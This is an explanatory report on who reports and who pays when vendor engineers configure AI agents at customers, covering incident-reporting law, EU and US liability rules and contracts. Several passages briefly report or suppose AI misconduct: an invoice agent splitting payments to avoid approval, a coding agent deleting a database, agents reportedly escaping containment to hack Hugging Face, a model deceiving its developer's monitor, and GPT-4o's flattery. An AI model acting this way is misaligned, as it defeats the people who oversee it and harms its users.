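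Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. A customer that copied only the central payment might see a smaller effect, or none. The auditors also measured a quantity and compared it with a legal limit. Deciding whether an agent "exceeded what its users meant to allow" takes more judgement, which gives a biased reporter more room and makes back-checking harder.

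### Three employers compared

In the light of the Gujarat results, each of the three ways to employ an embedded team creates a different conflict of interest:

| Employer | Reason to stay silent | Advantage for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The fault is in its own product | Direct contact with the people who can change the agent |
| Integrator | It wants the customer's next contract and the vendor's continued partnership | Sees the same agent at several customers |
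| Customer | The manager who bought the agent may look foolish | Loses money if the fault continues |

A vendor's engineers are less independent than Gujarat's auditors were before the reform, because those auditors at least worked for a separate firm. An integrator's engineers are in much the same position as those auditors, except that they may also have built the configuration they are assessing. The customer's own employees have the least to gain from protecting the product, but they may have to report the fault to the person who chose it. Nobody has compared how often the three kinds of team report faults, so this comparison is an inference from one experiment on pollution.

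Back-checks are the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. The wholesaler could pay someone whom the team did not choose to reread 20 of its 208 flagged traces each month. If the team wrongly dismisses five real faults as harmless each month, and the new reader recognises 70 per cent of the bad runs they read, the chance of exposing at least one is about 29 per cent in one month and 88 per cent over six. Occasional checks could reveal a habit of underreporting, though they would often miss an isolated case.

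According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recently signed AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence. An engineer who configures an agent for one customer does a different job, but the customer could hire a registered auditor to check the engineer's reports.

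### Inspectors who live near the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors full time at the nuclear power plants it oversees. Inspectors have to know their plant well, but after years beside its staff they might hesitate to criticise it. The Commission has therefore long limited an inspector's stay at one plant to seven years.

The Commission also employs the inspectors itself. Plant owners cover much of the cost through fees, but they pay those fees to the Commission, so no inspector's salary depends on pleasing a particular plant. Gujarat's central pool follows the same principle.

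Rotation would bring the wholesaler newcomers who don't yet see its workarounds as normal, but it would lose people who know which suppliers split their bills in half. Embedded teams often leave after weeks or months, long before a seven-year limit would apply, so the more useful part of the nuclear model for them is who pays the inspectors.

Independent inspectors can still miss a fault. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the plant while the lid was corroding, and the US Government Accountability Office later concluded that the Commission should have identified or prevented the corrosion.

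### What Fujitsu knew about Horizon

In the British Post Office scandal, technical staff knew about faults for years while the people harmed by them did not. Fujitsu built and supported Horizon, the accounting system that Post Office branches began to use around 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible, and it prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for offences such as theft and false accounting. A group of subpostmasters sued, and the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (2019) found that bugs in the system had created false shortfalls.

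The judgment shows how much the support staff had recorded. In 2006, one of them wrote that a fault had been around for years and affected a number of branches most weeks. In 2015, trouble at one branch led Fujitsu to search for other cases of a fault that could record the same cash delivery more than once. It found 112 cases at 88 branches over five years. According to Fujitsu's figures, people had already corrected 108 of them, one at a time. As with the nurses' repairs, each correction fixed the immediate problem but left the fault in place.

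Post Office and Fujitsu staff did not pass on some information about faults in Horizon, the Post Office's branch accounting system, because it was inconvenient. In 2010, staff from both organisations met to discuss a bug that had affected about 60 branches. The notes of the meeting, which a High Court judge later found very concerning, included a warning that the bug could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. That autumn the Post Office was prosecuting Seema Misra, a subpostmaster who blamed Horizon for the shortfall at her branch. A Fujitsu engineer had described the bug in a written note before the trial, but her defence never received it. She went to prison, and the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

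The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), an appendix to the judgment, lists the bugs and the years in which they affected branches. The subpostmasters could have used such a list at their trials. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office knew about problems but did not tell the subpostmasters who relied on the system. The judge found two Fujitsu witnesses extremely useful: Richard Roll, a former support engineer turned whistleblower, and the company's chief architect on the Post Office account, whom the Post Office had called. The judge also had "grave concerns" about evidence that other Fujitsu employees had given in earlier cases, and sent a file to the director of public prosecutions.

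In January 2024 Paul Patterson, who ran Fujitsu's European business, told a public inquiry that all parties had known about bugs since the system's introduction. He also said he was surprised that Fujitsu's witness statements had left out the details.

The comparison with embedded teams has limits. Horizon was conventional software, which behaves the same way given the same inputs in the same order, so engineers could in principle reproduce a bug and log it. An agent may act differently on the next run, which makes it easier to dismiss a report as a one-off. Fujitsu's support staff also worked mostly from their own offices. Engineers who sit beside the people an error hurts may find it harder to stay silent, though no study has tested this.

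Horizon also suggests that a customer won't always press its vendor for the truth. The Post Office was Fujitsu's customer, but it had its own reasons to defend the system. The wholesaler's suppliers are in the same position as the subpostmasters. If the agent's ledger shows an invoice as paid and the supplier insists that no money arrived, both the wholesaler and the vendor would find it convenient to believe the ledger.

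### The shortest route to the model maker

Using a vendor's engineers creates a conflict of interest, but it may be worth accepting for faults that only retraining can fix. A model maker's own engineer can show a colleague the trace the same day, while an integrator's engineer may have to open a support ticket with no guarantee that anyone will read it. The advantage shrinks when the vendor builds its agent on another company's model, because the vendor's engineers don't work for the model maker either.

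There is no known public account of a company changing a model because an embedded engineer reported a fault. In the nearest example, OpenAI retrained its long-running model after it misbehaved in limited use, but the users were OpenAI's own staff.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after ordinary users complained that the model had become excessively flattering. They needed no engineer on site because millions of people used the model and the fault was obvious. Ten unusual payments a month at one wholesaler would not cause a similar outcry, so an engineer's report would matter more there.

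The same episode shows that a short reporting route is not enough. OpenAI later disclosed that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off before the release. The company went ahead because its other tests and user trials looked good. A company could similarly set aside an embedded engineer's report of one worrying trace because a dashboard shows satisfied customers.

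A customer could try to get the benefits of both arrangements. The vendor's engineers would repair the agent and report faults to their colleagues, while the customer's finance manager received a copy of every report and arranged the back-checks. The manager would then know what the vendor had learned, and when.

### When the law requires a report

The European Union's *Article 73*, part of the EU AI Act, obliges the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to national authorities. The provider is broadly the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A serious incident, as DLA Piper (2025) summarises the definition, is one that leads to any of the following:

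- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law. According to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, the duty applies from December 2027 at the earliest.

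The duty probably would not apply to the invoice agent. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists the main high-risk uses as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Paying a wholesaler's suppliers is not on that list. The duty would more likely apply to an agent that screens job applicants.

For agents that do qualify, on-site engineers could make the provider more accountable. The 15-day limit runs from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. If the provider's own engineer saw the incident happen, the provider could hardly claim to have learned of it weeks later.

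Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident also may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities. An engineer who immediately rewrites the agent's instructions might stop the harm but destroy the evidence. Saving the old configuration and the traces first, and pausing the agent instead of rewriting its instructions, would reduce that risk.

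Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under the Act to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. It adds that, according to the European Commission, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. To comply, a model maker has to hear about incidents at its customers, so it has a reason to want reports from the field.

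*California SB 53* (2025) sets a higher threshold. It applies to frontier developers, companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

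The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two are the theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and loss of control of a model, both of which count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

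| Fault that an embedded team might find | Article 73, once it applies | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice agent splits payments to avoid the clerk | No, because the use is not high-risk | No, because the agent evaded the customer's control, not the developer's |
| A coding agent deletes a company's live database | Probably not, unless it is part of a high-risk system | No, because nobody was hurt and the loss is far below $1 billion |
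| A recruitment agent rejects applicants because of their ethnicity | Probably, as a breach of fundamental rights | No |
| An agent deceives the model maker's own monitor | Only if serious harm follows in a high-risk system | Possibly, if it shows a higher catastrophic risk |

These are interpretations of the two texts, not rulings, and DLA Piper notes that the EU Act leaves many terms undefined or vague. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. If a break-in at another company doesn't meet the threshold, almost nothing an embedded team finds in an accounts department will. In November 2026, the Governor of California released recommendations to expand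 incident reporting, but they are not yet law.

An engineer who thinks the vendor is hiding something has only partial protection for reporting it. SB 53's whistleblower rules cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A model maker's deployment engineer, who may work under sales, could easily fall outside the definition, and an integrator's engineer does not work for the developer. California's general whistleblower law still applies to employees whom SB 53 leaves out, including when they report violations of SB 53.

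Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers, but it may choose whether to review those from the public. Other customers would learn little from either kind of report, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them, once a year from 2027.

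## How responsibility is divided between vendor and customer

Suppose the wholesaler's finance manager is tired of waiting three days for staff to enter suppliers' new bank details. At the manager's request, the vendor's engineer lets the invoice agent edit those details and lifts the hold on payments to new accounts. Two weeks later, a fraudster posing as a regular supplier emails an invoice for €48,000 with a new account number. The agent updates the supplier's record and matches the invoice to a real purchase order. Because the sum exceeds €5,000, it asks the clerk for approval. The approval screen shows the supplier, the amount and the order, but not that the account number changed a minute earlier. The clerk approves the payment, and the wholesaler loses the money.

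The engineer's involvement might relieve the vendor of responsibility for the loss, because the customer asked for the change. But it might also make the vendor responsible, because its own employee made the change and could have refused.

### Why blame falls on the nearest person

A standard product works much the same way for every buyer, so a serious fault reflects on its maker. After thirty local changes, the vendor can reply that no other customer has had this problem and that this customer wanted its agent set up differently. Testing that reply would require rerunning the agent with and without each change, which the wholesaler probably can't do alone. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, call the general problem "distributed causation", meaning that no single party controlled every step that led to the harm.

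Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, people often blame whoever was closest to the machine. The front of a car crumples to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with little control over the system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor because they thought it held too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Yet the news coverage focused on human error.

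In Elish's account of the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, the rules created the crumple zone. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can have failed under those rules. A contract that requires the customer to review every payment could similarly put the blame for a mistake on the wholesaler's clerk, because the agent would count as working correctly once it had asked for approval.

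In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Investigators later found that the software had misclassified the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic braking did not work while Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

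Elish also describes an opposite case, in which the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could also learn of a malfunction only when patients said they felt pain. Misplaced blame is therefore most likely when people judge quickly and the operator appears to have had a choice, as the clerk did, though without the one relevant fact.

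Elish writes about how people perceive blame, not about legal liability. Because the examples are not a representative sample, they show that the pattern occurs but not how often. An embedded engineer could also become the crumple zone. The engineer's name is on the change, and both companies might prefer blaming one person's mistake to investigating why a busy manager's request was enough to remove a safeguard.

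### How the engineer's presence can count against the vendor

A vendor that doesn't embed staff with a customer can plausibly say it didn't know how the customer had set up its software. That claim is much harder to make if the vendor's engineer chose the agent's permissions, watched the agent use them and could have said no.

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) separates three layers of control over an agent. The developer sets its standing instructions and decides when it asks for confirmation, the deployer supplies credentials and transaction limits, and the user makes the immediate request. If the agent causes harm, an investigator would have to establish who created the dangerous condition, who could reasonably have prevented the harm, and what each party knew. In an ordinary sale, the vendor acts as developer and the customer as deployer. When a vendor's engineer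 sets permissions on site, the vendor also acts as a deployer, so it can blame less on the customer.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar line at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, objecting to talk of AI agents as if they were people. Ferguson said that when companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails later showed it had done what it was told. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, calls this the administration's clearest message yet on liability for autonomous agents. As Brinsa points out, the PocketOS deletion fits Ferguson's account only in part, because that agent broke its written rules but never exceeded its access.

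As an FTC commissioner in 2024, Ferguson dissented when the agency acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. As Brinsa summarises Ferguson's view, the maker of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is at fault only if it knows, or should know, that a particular customer means to use the product illegally. The FTC withdrew its order against Rytr at the end of 2025. Under such a test, an embedded engineer can affect whether the vendor is at fault, because what the engineer learns on site may count as the vendor's knowledge.

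Vendors could respond by having someone else make the change. An engineer might tell the wholesaler's own administrator which box to tick, so that the log shows only the customer's name. Using an integrator's engineer also distances the vendor somewhat, since the knowledge then belongs to another company. It is not known how common either arrangement is, but a customer that wants the vendor to take responsibility for a change should have the vendor's staff make it under their own accounts.

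### Hold harmless clauses in health records software

Hospitals had this dispute with their software vendors years before AI agents existed. In 2009, Ross Koppel, who had led the study of barcode scanners, and the software designer David Kreda described in the medical journal *JAMA* how clinical software vendors avoided liability. The vendors relied on the doctrine of the "learned intermediary", according to a summary of the article by Penn Medicine, part of Koppel's university. They argued that doctors, nurses and pharmacists, as experts, should notice when the software is wrong, and that those who didn't were responsible, along with their hospitals, even if they had followed the vendor's instructions exactly.

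Some of the faults were hard for clinicians to see. One program confused kilograms with pounds when it calculated doses by body weight, and another removed warnings about fatal drug allergies. A trauma team did catch software that miscalculated the pressure inside patients' skulls. If the team had missed it, the hospital would have been liable for the harm. Most contracts also barred hospitals from telling anyone else about such faults, including other hospitals that used the same software. Koppel and Kreda accepted that vendors should not be held responsible for misuse, or for medical circumstances that nobody could have foreseen.

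A "hold harmless" clause shifts this liability by having one party promise to cover the other's losses if an outsider makes a claim. ONC's *EHR Contracts* (2013), a buyer's guide commissioned by the US government's office for health information technology, gives an example in which the customer agrees to defend the vendor against any patient's claim arising from the software's operation, "regardless of the cause". A hospital that signed this would pay even for a bug the vendor knew about. The guide warns that the hospital's insurance might not cover such a promise. It also includes a mutual version, in which each side covers claims to the extent that its own acts or omissions caused them.

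The American Medical Informatics Association called hold harmless clauses unethical in a position paper, according to CAP Today's *Hold harmless clauses in health care IT contracts* (2011). A later government guide, ONC's *EHR Contracts Untangled* (2016), encourages buyers to assign each risk to the party with the most control over it, according to Mondaq's *ONC contracting guide aims to restore balanced bargaining*. A hospital could follow that advice only if its vendor would negotiate, and some vendors would not.

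Congress has done more to limit secrecy in health software contracts than to regulate liability. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, developers of certified health software may not restrict what users say about its usability, its security or their experience of using it. ONC's *The Communications Condition of Certification* (2022) explains that new contracts have had to omit such "gag clauses" since 30 June 2020, although the government did not enforce the rule until April 2021. *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption* reports that most earlier contracts had clauses that kept hospitals from sharing safety problems. The rule does not address who pays when the software causes harm, so a hospital that is now free to warn others about a fault may still have to cover the vendor's losses from it.

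The regulation, eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications*, lets a developer restrict what its own employees and contractors say. It makes an exception for some reports, such as those that tell government agencies, accreditation bodies or patient safety organisations about hazards. No comparable general rule protects companies that buy AI agents. If one did, the wholesaler's clerk could warn other wholesalers about a fault, but the vendor could forbid its engineer to do so. The engineer could still report a hazard to an agency, if one existed that collected such reports.

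Vendors of electronic health records have still faced legal consequences for some of their conduct. *Electronic Health Record Legal Settlements in the US* (Apathy, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes the allegations behind vendors' settlements since 2009, which include violations of the government's certification requirements. Authorities may find it easier to prove that a vendor misdescribed its product than to prove that the product, rather than a nurse, caused an injury.

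*Five Strategies for a Safer EHR Modernization Journey* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party knows. Vendors should share what they have learned from all their customers about configuring and monitoring the software, while each health system looks after its own clinical content, such as the items doctors can order. Similarly, the AI vendor would have to warn the wholesaler that fraudsters target agents that can edit bank details, and the wholesaler would have to know which of its suppliers had changed banks.

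### What AI service contracts promise

In 2025, the published business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic followed the usual pattern for software. Each company promised to defend customers against claims that its service infringed someone's intellectual property, but excluded claims that arose from combining the service with technology the company had not supplied, as happens when an agent works inside a customer's accounting system. Each also excluded lost profits and similar indirect losses, capped most of its liability at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, and made no promise to reimburse a customer for a payment made to a fraudster.

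Embedded work usually has its own agreement, often called a statement of work, which vendors seldom publish. A buyer should check how the agreement handles acceptance, the point at which the customer confirms that the work meets the agreed tests. Software contracts often give the customer a fixed period to object and treat silence as consent. The wholesaler might accept the agent on day 40, after it has passed tests on last year's invoices. If the engineer widens the agent's permissions on day 60, nobody has tested or accepted that change unless the agreement requires a written change order.

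Some AI vendors also disclaim the uses their customers intend. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a study of official guidance on AI tools that draft doctors' notes, reports that Ontario tells healthcare organisations to be cautious if a vendor disclaims use in "high-risk contexts", because healthcare is usually high-risk. The study concludes that a vendor's assurances can't replace the reliability that the clinician must guarantee in each consultation. This is close to the learned intermediary doctrine, although here regulators warn buyers in advance.

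A cap tied to past fees gives the vendor the least to lose at the start of an engagement, when the configuration is newest. Imagine that a safer version of the engineer's change, which shows the new account number on the approval screen, takes three more hours at €150, or €450. If the quick version carries a 2 per cent chance of a €48,000 loss, it costs the two companies €960 on average, so the safer version is worth building. For the vendor alone, it is worth building only if

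k × €960 > €450,

where k is the share of the loss that the vendor expects to bear. That share has to exceed about 47 per cent. The table assumes that the wholesaler pays €10,000 a month:

| Monthly fees paid so far | Cap on liability | Vendor's expected cost if it is sure to pay up to the cap | If the wholesaler can prove fault only half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10,000 | €200 | €100 |
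| 3 | €30,000 | €600 | €300 |
| 5 | €50,000 | €960 | €480 |

After one month, the vendor would save money by skipping the safer version. After three, it would build the safer version only if it expected the wholesaler to be able to prove fault. Good records therefore affect how carefully the vendor works as well as who pays afterwards. The calculation leaves out the vendor's reputation and its hope of a renewal, which may matter more than €450. Both have less influence when a customer is unlikely to trace a fault to the vendor.

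The vendor and the wholesaler could improve on this by setting the cap at a fixed sum from the first day, or by not applying it to losses caused by permission changes that the vendor's staff made without written approval.

### European law in December 2026

The EU AI Act divides duties between the provider, usually the vendor, and the deployer. The strictest duties and the duty to report incidents cover only high-risk systems, so they would apply to an agent that ranks the wholesaler's job applicants but not to the invoice agent.

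Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

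The Act doesn't require these overseers to be the deployer's own employees, so a customer could probably give the task to an embedded engineer. The customer would still be responsible for the oversight. To meet the standard, the engineer would need the authority to stop the agent without first asking a manager at the vendor.

Article 25 describes how a company can become a provider without meaning to. This happens if it does one of three things:

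- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, roughly one that the original provider did not plan for and that affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements
- changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk

If the wholesaler's IT staff extended the invoice agent to rank applicants for warehouse jobs, the wholesaler would take on the provider's duties. If an integrator did so on its own initiative, the integrator might take them on instead. The text leaves unclear who has made a modification when one company requests it and another carries it out, which is how embedded teams normally work. The original provider must help the new one with information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. This exception gives vendors a legal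 reason to write disclaimers like those that worried Ontario.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Medsker and Virmani note that a package of amendments has delayed meaningful enforcement to 2027–2028. The duties for listed uses such as recruitment now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as toys, start in August 2028. Makers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including giving documentation to companies that build on their models.

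The AI Act is mostly about preventing harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation, and it covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect even if nobody was careless. But a wholesaler that loses €48,000 can't claim under it, because only natural persons can, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of private data.

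For people who can claim under it, the directive supports the view that an embedded team makes the vendor more accountable. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses that defence if the defect came from software, an update or a substantial modification within its control. Changes that it authorised others to make count as within its control. Suppose an agent manages the wholesaler's cold store, the vendor's engineer relaxes a temperature alarm, and a shopper falls ill from spoiled meat. The vendor could not escape liability merely because the engineer made the change after the sale. If the wholesaler's own staff had substantially modified the agent without the vendor's consent and put it back into service, the wholesaler could count as the manufacturer.

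A contract between the two companies can't take away the shopper's rights under the directive. Courts can also order a defendant to disclose evidence, and they presume the product was defective if it fails to do so. A vendor that deletes its traces would therefore take a considerable risk. The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to bring fault-based claims for harm from AI. A company that suffers a purely financial loss has to rely on its contract and national law.

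### American law in December 2026

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal court considered whether a software vendor can be liable for decisions its customers delegate to it. Derek Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and alleged that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024, the court ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' "agent" in the legal sense, because they had allegedly delegated to it the traditional task of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. In May 2025, the court let the age claims proceed on behalf of a nationwide group.

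The 2024 ruling allowed the case to continue without finding that the software discriminated. It concerns employment law, so it doesn't carry over directly to invoices. But the court distinguished software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria from software that takes part in the decision. A vendor whose engineers help choose the criteria would find it harder to argue that it only supplied a tool.

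California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars civil defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to the vendor, an integrator and the customer. Each can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else, such as one of the other companies or a clerk, was partly at fault.

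The FTC can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceptively, and Ferguson wants to use its existing powers instead of seeking new laws. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR after recent security incidents. He expects companies to need tamper-proof logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits applied. As Brinsa notes, however, no rule, statute or court decision supports Ferguson's remarks. On the day of the Rytr dissent, Ferguson backed a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do, which suggests that a vendor's marketing claims are more likely to be targeted than its engineers' configuration choices.

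Criminal law is a poorer fit. Zweifel-Keegan reports that law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents because they require a person to have intended the access.

### Who answers for the €48,000

The fraudster is liable but has probably disappeared. The real supplier has done nothing wrong and is normally still owed for its goods, so the wholesaler bears the whole loss unless it can find someone to share it. The table assumes that the wholesaler had paid three months' fees and, for the American rules, that the same events took place in California.

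| Rule | What it means for the vendor | What it means for the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| The contract | Pays if its engineer's work fell below the promised standard, up to €30,000 | Bears at least €18,000 |
| EU AI Act | No high-risk duties | No high-risk duties |
| Product Liability Directive | Not liable | Cannot claim, as a company with a financial loss |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | No direct effect outside employment law | No direct effect |
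| AB 316 | Cannot plead that the agent acted autonomously | Cannot plead it either, for example if the supplier sues |
| FTC | At risk if it advertised protection against fraud that the agent lacked | At risk mainly if consumers lose out |

Nearly everything therefore depends on the contract. In many American states, a business can't avoid its contract's terms by suing for negligence if its loss is purely financial. However, the €30,000 cap might not hold if the engineer had been reckless, since many legal systems don't let a company limit its liability for deliberate wrongdoing, and some extend this to gross negligence.

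The manager's request would be the most important evidence. If the manager asked in writing for the agent to edit bank details, and the engineer replied that this would expose the company to fraud, the wholesaler will probably bear the loss. If the manager asked only for faster updates and the engineer chose the quickest way to provide them, the vendor is in a much weaker position, because it chose the method. The permission log would show whether the engineer granted more than the manager had asked for, and whose account made the change. Test records would show whether anyone had first tried a false change of bank details.

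The trace may point to another party. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether a payee's name matches the account number, although companies can opt out when they send payments in batches. If the bank returned a warning and the agent went ahead, the vendor would have to explain why. If the bank failed to make a required check, it might have to compensate the wholesaler. If the wholesaler had opted out to save time, its case would be weaker.

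The clerk's share of responsibility depends on a copy of the approval screen as it looked that day, which few companies would think to keep. The log shows that the clerk approved €48,000 to a named supplier. Without the copy, nobody can tell that the clerk never saw the change of account, and a later redesign of the screen could make the clerk's mistake look careless. The missing indicator best explains that mistake, as it does the operators' mistake at Three Mile Island.

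The manager may have asked for the change by telephone, and the engineer may have written only "permissions updated as requested". Each company will then give an account of the call that favours itself. A log that records who decided on each adaptation and why would prevent this if both companies held a copy and the manager had to confirm each entry.

The records also have to last until someone discovers the fraud. If the real supplier gives its customers 60 days to pay, it may not ask about the missing money until two months after the fraud. By then, a vendor that keeps traces for only 30 days would have deleted the evidence. The AI Act's six-month minimum would not help, because it covers only high-risk systems. The wholesaler would have to write its own minimum into the contract, and keep its own copy of the traces in case it ended up in a lawsuit with the vendor.
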